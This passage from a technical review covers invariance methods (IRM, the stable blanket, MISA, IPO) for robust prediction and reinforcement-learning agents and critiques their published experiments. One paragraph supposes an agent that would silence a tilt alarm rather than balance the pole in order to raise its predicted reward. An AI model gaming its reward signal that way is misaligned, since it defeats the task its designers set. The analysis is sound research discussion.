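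The choice of training environments still matters because it determines which of the four solutions has the lowest error. IRMv1 selects $0.8X_1$ if the average $\beta$ is between 0.29 and 0.71. Adding environments with $\beta$ below 0.28, however many, would leave it with the wrong solution.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same error rates. In a standard network, IRMv1 and pooled training performed about equally badly. In a network that processed the digit's shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit example, IRMv1 was more clearly worse than pooled training. With the error rates that Arjovsky and colleagues had used, IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training in the standard network.

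Finite data can cause the opposite error, because the estimated error rate of $X_1$ differs slightly between environments, and so does its best weight. Kamath and colleagues imitated this effect by changing the rates in a similar example by at most 0.005. Only the zero predictor, which ignores the useful bit, then satisfied the exact constraint in the practical version of IRM. A moderate penalty allows small differences, but nobody has a principled way to choose its size.

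### Stable features that are not causes

In the two-bit example, the equations generate both bits from the label, so even when IRM finds the right predictor, that predictor relies on an effect of the label, $X_1$, rather than a cause. The data would have the same distribution if $X_1$ came first and the label were a copy of it with the wrong sign 10% of the time, so comparing environments that differ only in $\beta$ cannot show which came first.

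Effects like $X_1$ are often worth keeping. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) define a set, the stable blanket, that includes them. It contains the target's parents, the target's stable effects, and any other parents of those effects. A direct effect of the target is stable if no environment intervenes on it or on another direct effect of the target that causes it, directly or indirectly.

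If the environments change nothing, the stable blanket contains everything useful for predicting the target. If they intervene on every variable except the target, it contains only the target's parents. Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket gives the lowest average squared error of any set whose predictions stay the same in all environments.

Their main example translates naturally into a problem with sensors. Suppose an agent wants to know the pole's current angle $Y$ and has three clues:

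$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + I + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = Y + \varepsilon_3$$

Here $X_1$ is a forecast from the previous state, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are sensor readings. The second sensor has an offset $I$ that depends on the room. (The published equation also adds $I$ to $X_3$, but this contradicts the accompanying text.) Let $X_1$ and the noise terms have variance 1, and let the offset be $-1$ in one training room and $1$ in the other. The mean squared errors are:

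| Clues used | Training rooms | New room with offset 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, the only cause | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$, the stable blanket | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three, by pooled regression | 0.4 | 1.36 |

Sensor readings are generally effects of the state, not causes of it, so an agent that can't observe the state directly has to rely on effects. If the agent used only causes, it would discard a useful sensor and double its error.

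Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, strengthen the result by proving that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment, not just on average. They also tested the idea on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and a pair of sensors, one infrared and one visible-light, at each of three positions. The task was to predict a label computed from the first infrared sensor while an opponent interfered with the third pair.

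According to the device's partial causal graph, only the colour settings belonged in the stable blanket, but predictors that also used the second pair of sensors were more accurate. Kühne and colleagues suspect that a hidden influence such as background light affects all the sensors, which would make the second pair informative about the first without causing it. A method that chose its variables by comparing three training environments, without using the graph, tied for the lowest error once the opponent could choose from at least five environments.

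Strict invariance can still discard too much. Kühne and colleagues give an example that could describe a sensor with two modes. In one mode it always reports correctly whether the pole leans left or right, and in the other it is wrong 10% of the time. The mode depends on both the lean and the room. No non-empty set of variables is invariant, because what the mode and the reading indicate about the lean varies slightly between rooms. The stable blanket is therefore empty and the agent has to guess, even though trusting the sensor would make it right at least 90% of the time in every room.

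The stable blanket is less useful for the reward itself, because the agent's observation contains none of the reward's effects. If there are also no hidden variables, the stable blanket is just the reward's parents.

### Hidden variables

A hidden variable can make the best prediction differ from the causal effect. Suppose a human operator sets a motor to $x$, partly in response to conditions $u$ that the agent can't see:

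$$x = u + w, \qquad R = x + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the operator's arbitrary variation, and $u$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1. If $w$ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the best slope for predicting the reward from $x$ is 1.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Ordinary ICP rejects every set and returns nothing, even though $x$ affects the reward. IRM has the same difficulty because no single slope is best in both environments.

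Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for this case. It looks for a coefficient $\gamma$ such that $R-\gamma x$ has the same distribution in every environment, even if this remainder is correlated with $x$. Only the true causal effect, $\gamma=1$, works here. The guarantee against false causes still holds if the environments don't change the hidden variable's distribution. However, ordinary regression can't find $\gamma$, so the method may have to search a grid of values, which quickly becomes impractical as variables are added.

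Whether the agent should use 1 or 1.5 depends on who sets the motor. While the operator sets it in the first environment, 1.5 forecasts the reward better, with an error variance of 1.5 instead of 2. If the agent takes over and raises the setting by one unit, the reward rises by 1. An agent that expected 1.5 would overestimate the benefit and might accept more energy use or wear than the gain justifies.

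If hidden variables break ICP's assumptions and nobody notices, the damage may be limited. Often every set of variables fails the invariance test and ICP returns nothing. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, any wrong variables ICP returns are likely to be indirect causes of the target, not its effects. This would be a harmless mistake for an agent, which needs the reward's indirect causes anyway.

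### The claim that IRM recovers causal features

An invariant feature need not be causal. The stable sensor $X_3$ is not causal, but no environment changes its relation to the angle. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) still equates the two kinds of feature. It states that any solution to IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough, and a related proof in the paper assumes that a feature whose relation to the target never changes must be causal.

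The claim could hold under a strong enough diversity assumption. Fokoué requires that the environments "span the do-distribution" but doesn't define the phrase precisely. If it means that the environments intervene on every variable except the target, then the stable blanket shrinks to the target's parents, and stable features are causal. The environments would then have to include some where the good sensor is broken. For an agent, they would also have to include interventions on the reward's ancestors, which the block MDP rules out.

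Kamath and colleagues examine a more modest kind of diversity, in which the environments belong to a family described by a few parameters. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters (a strong form of smoothness), then almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant across the family. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the way the probabilities depend on the parameters can change just outside the range those environments cover.

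"Almost any" excludes special coincidences, such as two rooms with exactly the same lamp. These would be rare if environments were drawn at random, but are common when one person equips all the rooms. The result also concerns invariance rather than causation, so it would still allow an agent to keep a stable sensor.

Fokoué also recommends the gradient penalty of IRMv1 for practical use. In the two-bit example, the penalty works if the training environments cover all values of $\beta$ evenly, because $\beta$ then averages 0.5. It fails if they cover only values below 0.28. Diversity must therefore mean covering the range of possible changes, which is a much stronger requirement than having many different environments.

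### Whether control needs causes

The definition of a model-irrelevance abstraction concerns only prediction, not causes. If the reward's ancestors satisfy it, so does any reversible recoding of them. For example, an agent could store the sum and difference of the pole's angle and velocity instead of the two values, and act just as well. Liu and colleagues note that accurate prediction can leave latent variables mixed in this way. Separating them matters for control mainly when the mixture includes a nuisance feature, because the agent can't discard the wall's colour until it has separated the colour from the angle.

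The agent does need to know the effects of its own *actions*. In a block MDP, it can learn these by prediction alone, because the observation reveals the whole latent state, so no hidden variable can influence both the action and the outcome. The motor example violates that condition because the operator saw something the agent couldn't.

Causes also matter when the agent can tamper with the features it uses. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A driver who wants a lower premium may install more safety features, which reduces the risk, or choose another colour, which doesn't. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket serves the insurer at least as well as predicting from the parents when drivers seek a favourable prediction at some cost to themselves. But the blanket must exclude any effect of the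 target that drivers can manipulate.

An agent that plans by maximising its own predicted reward is in much the same position as the driver. Suppose that in every training room, a tilt alarm sounds whenever the pole leans too far. The alarm is a stable feature, and a reward model may reasonably use it. If the agent can also switch the alarm off, it may plan to do that instead of balancing the pole. An agent that tried the switch during training would learn that silencing the alarm doesn't raise the reward. An agent that learns only from recorded data in which nobody touched the switch can't learn this, however many rooms the recordings come from.

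## What experiments with reinforcement-learning agents show

The two invariance methods designed for agents, MISA and IPO, both date from 2020. The papers that introduced them report seven experiments, but only four measure how well an agent acts in a new environment. The other three measure prediction errors.

### Three prediction tests of MISA

Zhang and colleagues first tested linear MISA on a state of three numbers that change as follows:

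$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The distributions of the noise terms vary across environments. Nothing depends on the current value of $x_3$, so it is a nuisance feature. Linear MISA selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ using data from three environments. Zhang and colleagues then fitted one linear model to these two variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that fixed $x_3$ at unusual values. The two-variable model generalized without error, while the three-variable model's error could grow without limit.

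Limited data is enough to explain the second model's failure, as it was for the copied angle. Suppose all the noise has variance 1 and the model learns to predict the next $x_2$ from 1,000 transitions. The correct weight on $x_3$ is zero, but the estimate will typically be off by about 0.022. If a new environment sets $x_3$ to 1,000, the prediction will be off by about 22. A hundred times as much data would reduce that error to about 2.

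The second test used images from Cheetah Run, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Zhang and colleagues trained nonlinear MISA to predict what happens next in two environments with randomly chosen background colours, then measured its error on two other random colours. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. MISA did better with two training backgrounds than with one, and better than a pooled model trained on the same two. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and Zhang and colleagues found the method "very brittle to tune".

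MISA's advantage over the pooled model may not come from its invariance penalty, since its private encoders and dynamics models can capture the background colour without any penalty. Testing a version with these parts but no environment classifier would show how much the classifier contributes.

In the third test, an expert policy controlled the cheetah using its true joint positions and speeds. Zhang and colleagues recorded the expert from one camera angle in each of two training environments, trained models to predict its actions from the images, and tested them on a third angle. MISA's error on the new angle grew much more slowly than that of models trained on one angle or on pooled data.

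This design suits MISA. The expert never saw the images, so it visited the same states equally often in both environments, and MISA's classifier created no pressure to delete part of the true state. The test also measured errors in single actions, not how well a robot runs when it acts on the predictions. A small error can lead the robot into a position that the expert never visited, where its next error may be larger.

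### The cart-pole with a copied reading

Only the fourth test trained an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent had to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Its observation contained the true state, a copy of the state's last number multiplied by a factor, and a number identifying the environment. As in the earlier cart-pole example, the factor was 1 or 2 in training and 3 in the test. Zhang and colleagues added random noise with variance 0.01 to the true state but none to the copy, which made the copy the more accurate reading during training.

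One experiment added MISA to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of return. It compared this version with SAC trained on pooled data and SAC with IRM's penalty on the return estimate. Over ten seeds, MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either alternative.

Noise can't fully explain why pooled training did worse, because the pooled agent also failed in an extra experiment without noise. The cause of that failure is unclear, because the environment number presumably took a new value in the test, just as the factor did, and a network that relied on either one could fail. A pooled agent could also use the environment number to work out the factor, then divide the copy by it to get a perfect reading in both training environments. Testing the agent with only one of the two extra numbers would show which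 caused the failure.

MISA's code also had a penalty that favours small representations. Such a penalty can help remove a redundant copy even in an agent that never compares environments. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the pooled agent had the same penalty. They also describe the result as a gap rather than the reward earned in the test, and an agent can have a small gap because it performs poorly everywhere.

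### IPO with a thousand distracting readings

Sonar and colleagues tested IPO on a harder version of the copied-sensor problem, using a linear-quadratic regulator. In this control problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the agent tries to keep a sum of squared states and actions small. The state consisted of 20 numbers. The agent received 20 readings that determined the state exactly and 1,000 distracting readings that mixed the same 20 numbers differently in each environment.

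The table gives the average cost in a new environment over ten seeds, where lower is better. The two-layer policy multiplies two tables of weights, which adds weights to train but doesn't allow any new kind of policy.

| Training environments | Pooled training | Pooled training, two layers | IPO without an encoder | IPO with a learned encoder | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 71.3 | 32.1 |
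| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 5.4. But they depend on the number of distracting readings. With 100 readings instead of 1,000, and five training environments, the two-layer pooled policy had the lowest cost at 36.3, compared with 38.5 for IPO with an encoder and 42.5 for IPO without one.

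IPO's lower costs must come from the path that training takes, as expected from the earlier argument about IPO, because its constraint alone can't explain them. For a policy to be optimal in every training environment, its weights on the true and distracting readings must have the same combined effect in each one. Each environment after the first adds 20 equations for the 1,000 distractor weights that determine an action, so it would take 51 environments to force all those weights to zero. With ten or fewer, infinitely many policies that use the distractors are still optimal in training, and all of them satisfy IPO's constraint.

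That path depends on the number of weights and the learning rate as well as the game between policies. IPO trains one policy per environment, so it has more weights than ordinary pooled training, and it used half the learning rate. The two-layer results show that extra weights can matter even when they don't change which policies can be expressed. A useful control would average the same number of policies and train them at IPO's learning rate, but reward each one for performance on all environments together. Sonar and colleagues don't report one.

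### IPO with coloured keys and stiff doors

The key-and-door task tests the same idea in a small grid world. Sonar and colleagues trained agents on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and tested them on 50 layouts with grey keys. The agent saw red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. Agents earn more reward for finishing sooner, up to 1.

IPO and PPO (the pooled method) both averaged a reward of 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 and PPO 0.80. The standard deviation over ten seeds was 0.03 for IPO and 0.12 for PPO, so the difference of 0.05 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. This is weak evidence that IPO earns a higher average reward with grey keys, and somewhat better evidence that its results are more consistent.

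In the third task, a robot with a hook had to open a door. It trained on hinges with friction of 0 and 0.1 and was tested on hinges with friction from 1.1 to 1.5. At friction 1.1, IPO opened 99% of the doors and PPO opened 96.6%. At friction 1.5, IPO opened 81% and PPO opened 78.2%. With only five seeds, the difference is about twice its standard error at friction 1.1 and about a third of its standard error at friction 1.5.

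IPO and PPO differed more clearly in how the robots opened the doors. With IPO, the robot learned to hook the handle in all five runs. With PPO, it learned to hook the handle in one run, to push with the outside of the hook in three, and to mix the two techniques in the other. Both techniques work when friction is low, but hooking works better when friction is high.

This result has little to do with removing spurious features, because the robot observed the position and velocity of its hook and the position of the handle, but not the friction, which was the quantity that changed. The experiment tests whether training finds a robust way to act when several ways succeed.

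### Giving the agent the right features

These experiments used the algorithms and networks of 2020, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. A December 2025 comparison by da Costa Cunha and colleagues found a much larger effect, but it tested a different question. They gave a cart-pole agent the four true state variables and eight spurious features. In four training domains, the spurious features carried a signal about the best action, in a form specific to each domain. In the test, these features were pure noise.

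CausalPPO received only the four true variables, while ordinary PPO received all twelve. The maximum score is 500:

| Cart-pole | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test | Ordinary PPO, training | Ordinary PPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Pole twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

In testing, ordinary PPO scores about the same as an agent that pushes at random. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can do when it relies on spurious features and how much it can gain if someone removes them. It can't show that testing for invariance would find those features, because neither agent compared the four domains to decide what to ignore.

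The heavy pole also shows why a small gap between training and test scores is an incomplete measure of success. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that CausalPPO removed 99.8% of this gap, but it scored 144 points less than ordinary PPO in training. The four variables are enough to balance the pole, so something else limited its learning. It may have had too little training, or an unlucky set of runs, since their studies used only three to five seeds.

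### What a learned representation retains

An agent may perform well in a new environment even though its representation still contains the nuisance features. Researchers can check for these features with a probe, a small network trained to predict a feature from the frozen representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains the feature, though the agent may not use it. The feature may also be present when the probe fails, because a more powerful probe might still predict it.

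*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) used probes in a study of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The simulated robots varied in which legs or joints worked (the dynamics label) and in the desired movement (the goal label). The method learned a separate code for each label and trained it to stay similar when only the other label changed. It then combined the codes to infer rewards for new pairs of labels.

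Two-layer probes gave the following accuracies:

| Representation | Predicting the dynamics | Predicting the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics code | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Goal code | 34.5% | 97.1% |
| Chance | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Each code therefore retained some information it was supposed to exclude. The dynamics code's accuracy on the goal was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, and the goal code's accuracy on the dynamics was about a fifth of the way. Gui and colleagues attribute this mainly to their training loss, which tolerates some similarity between examples that should differ. The robot's state may also reveal both labels, since a robot running forwards is in different states from one running backwards.

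The high accuracies in the table are less informative than they look. The dynamics encoder received the dynamics label as an input, and the goal encoder received the goal label, so a probe can succeed by recovering a label that the encoder passed on. The low accuracies are more informative because the encoders didn't receive those labels directly.

The study also tested TraIRL, an earlier method that learns a single representation shared across environments. TraIRL reached 96% to 98% of the expert's return when only the dynamics changed. When the goal changed too, it reached 50% to 57%, while ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97%. This supports the argument for keeping differences that affect the best action. However, the best alternative without separate codes was only 3 to 7 percentage points behind ConTraIRL.

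All these scores depend on some data from the new environment, because every method received a fifth of the states from one expert run for each new pair of labels. In a cheetah-like robot, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95% with a fifth of the states to 53% with a tenth, 27% with a twentieth and 4% with none. Separating dynamics from goals may help ConTraIRL use a small amount of new data, but it did not remove the need for that data.

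In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) measured nuisance information more directly, though their method uses neither environment labels nor an invariance objective. They divided an image representation into parts meant to be relevant or irrelevant to reward. Then they rendered the same simulated states with two backgrounds and measured which parts changed. In two tasks, 21% and 26% of the change fell in the reward-relevant parts, compared with 56% and 54% in the corresponding parts of the original representation.

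Unlike many comparisons between environments, this test kept the robot's states, actions and rewards identical in each pair of images, so the background alone caused the change in the representation. The same test could show whether MISA removes a wall's colour without also removing the pole's angle.

However, it isn't clear that better separation caused the better planning. In the task of turning an object with a robotic finger, the new background raised the original model's score from 0.067 to 0.087, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. CausalDreamer scored higher with both backgrounds, but the new background hadn't lowered the original model's score, so there was no loss for better separation to reverse. The part of the model that predicts rewards during planning also uses the entire representation, including the parts meant to be irrelevant. Jha and colleagues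 used 20 seeds per task but no significance tests.

### Whether IRM's gains survive fair tuning

IRM is easier to test in supervised learning, because changing its penalty doesn't change the data. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, earlier benchmarks gave it little support. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, introduced DomainBed, whose results cast doubt on IRM's advantage over pooled training in standard tests. Tests on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring differences between data sources, showed no consistent advantage either. A study of language inference found that IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when researchers built environments in which a known bias varied.

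The November 2026 text study also built its environments this way. For example, it inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. It tried three kinds of spurious correlation on three data sets and averaged the results over three seeds. IRM beat pooled training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data resembling the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than pooled training.

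IRM had some advantage in this comparison because the study tried penalty weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100 based on accuracy under the reversed correlations. A designer who doesn't know the new environment can't choose a penalty this way. Pooled training has no such penalty, so it got no matching benefit.

This choice doesn't explain all of IRM's gains. In the tuning experiment, pooled training scored 41% on news articles with inserted words when 20% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, while IRM scored between 76% and 80% at all four weights. But when the training labels were correct, pooled training scored 80.7% and IRM with the chosen weight only 73.3%. The label noise had made the inserted words more useful than the real text for prediction during training, much as noise on the true state made the copied reading useful in the cart-pole.

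The tuning results also conflict with the paper's main results for correlations created by a hidden common cause. In tuning, pooled training beat IRM in all 12 combinations of data set and label noise. In the main results, IRM beat pooled training, and the paper states that every version of IRM did so consistently. This conflict is unexplained, so the three main results for hidden common causes deserve less confidence than the other six.

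A separate test shows that a penalty can work well on one problem and badly on another. Actors' names were inserted into film reviews as misleading clues to whether a review was positive. Overall test accuracy was 73.9% with pooled training, 74.5% with IRM at a penalty weight of 10, and 70.4% with IRM at the weight of 100 chosen earlier. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much with three seeds. The larger penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews where the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews without inserted names.

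IRM can therefore produce large gains when the environments expose a strong spurious correlation, and some of these gains don't depend on a precisely chosen penalty. There is much less evidence that a designer can choose a good penalty without seeing the test environment, or that natural environments usually vary in the way IRM requires. In the warfarin study, too, invariance helped only after the experimenters had added a misleading feature. The text experiments also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so they don't test how IRM shapes an agent's encoder.

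### Comparisons that are still missing

The original papers on MISA and IPO don't compare the two methods or include recurrent agents, which can learn from their history which environment they are in. A fair comparison would include both methods, a recurrent agent and pooled training, all with similar numbers of weights and equal tuning effort. Researchers would choose every penalty using a training environment set aside for that purpose, and use the test environment only once.

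Such a comparison should also vary the number of environments while keeping the total number of samples fixed. Zhang and colleagues compared one background with two, and Sonar and colleagues varied the number of environments in their linear problem. Neither result settles whether an agent that learns from images benefits more from new environments or from more data from the existing ones.

MISA should also be tested with an agent that visits different states in different environments. Episodes could start with the pole leaning slightly in one room and steeply in another, and a probe could measure how accurately the shared code retains the pole's angle and velocity. If the environment classifier removes this information, as the calculation for nonlinear MISA suggests it can, the probe's accuracy should fall as the classifier's weight rises. The designer should then measure reward in a third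 room, because a code that contains nothing about the wall is still of little use if it has also lost the pole's angle and velocity.

The cart-pole task from da Costa Cunha and colleagues would be an easy place to start because it already has four training domains, a strong spurious signal and a known set of correct features. MISA and IPO could receive all twelve features and the domain labels, and CausalPPO would show what an agent can achieve when it is given the four correct features.
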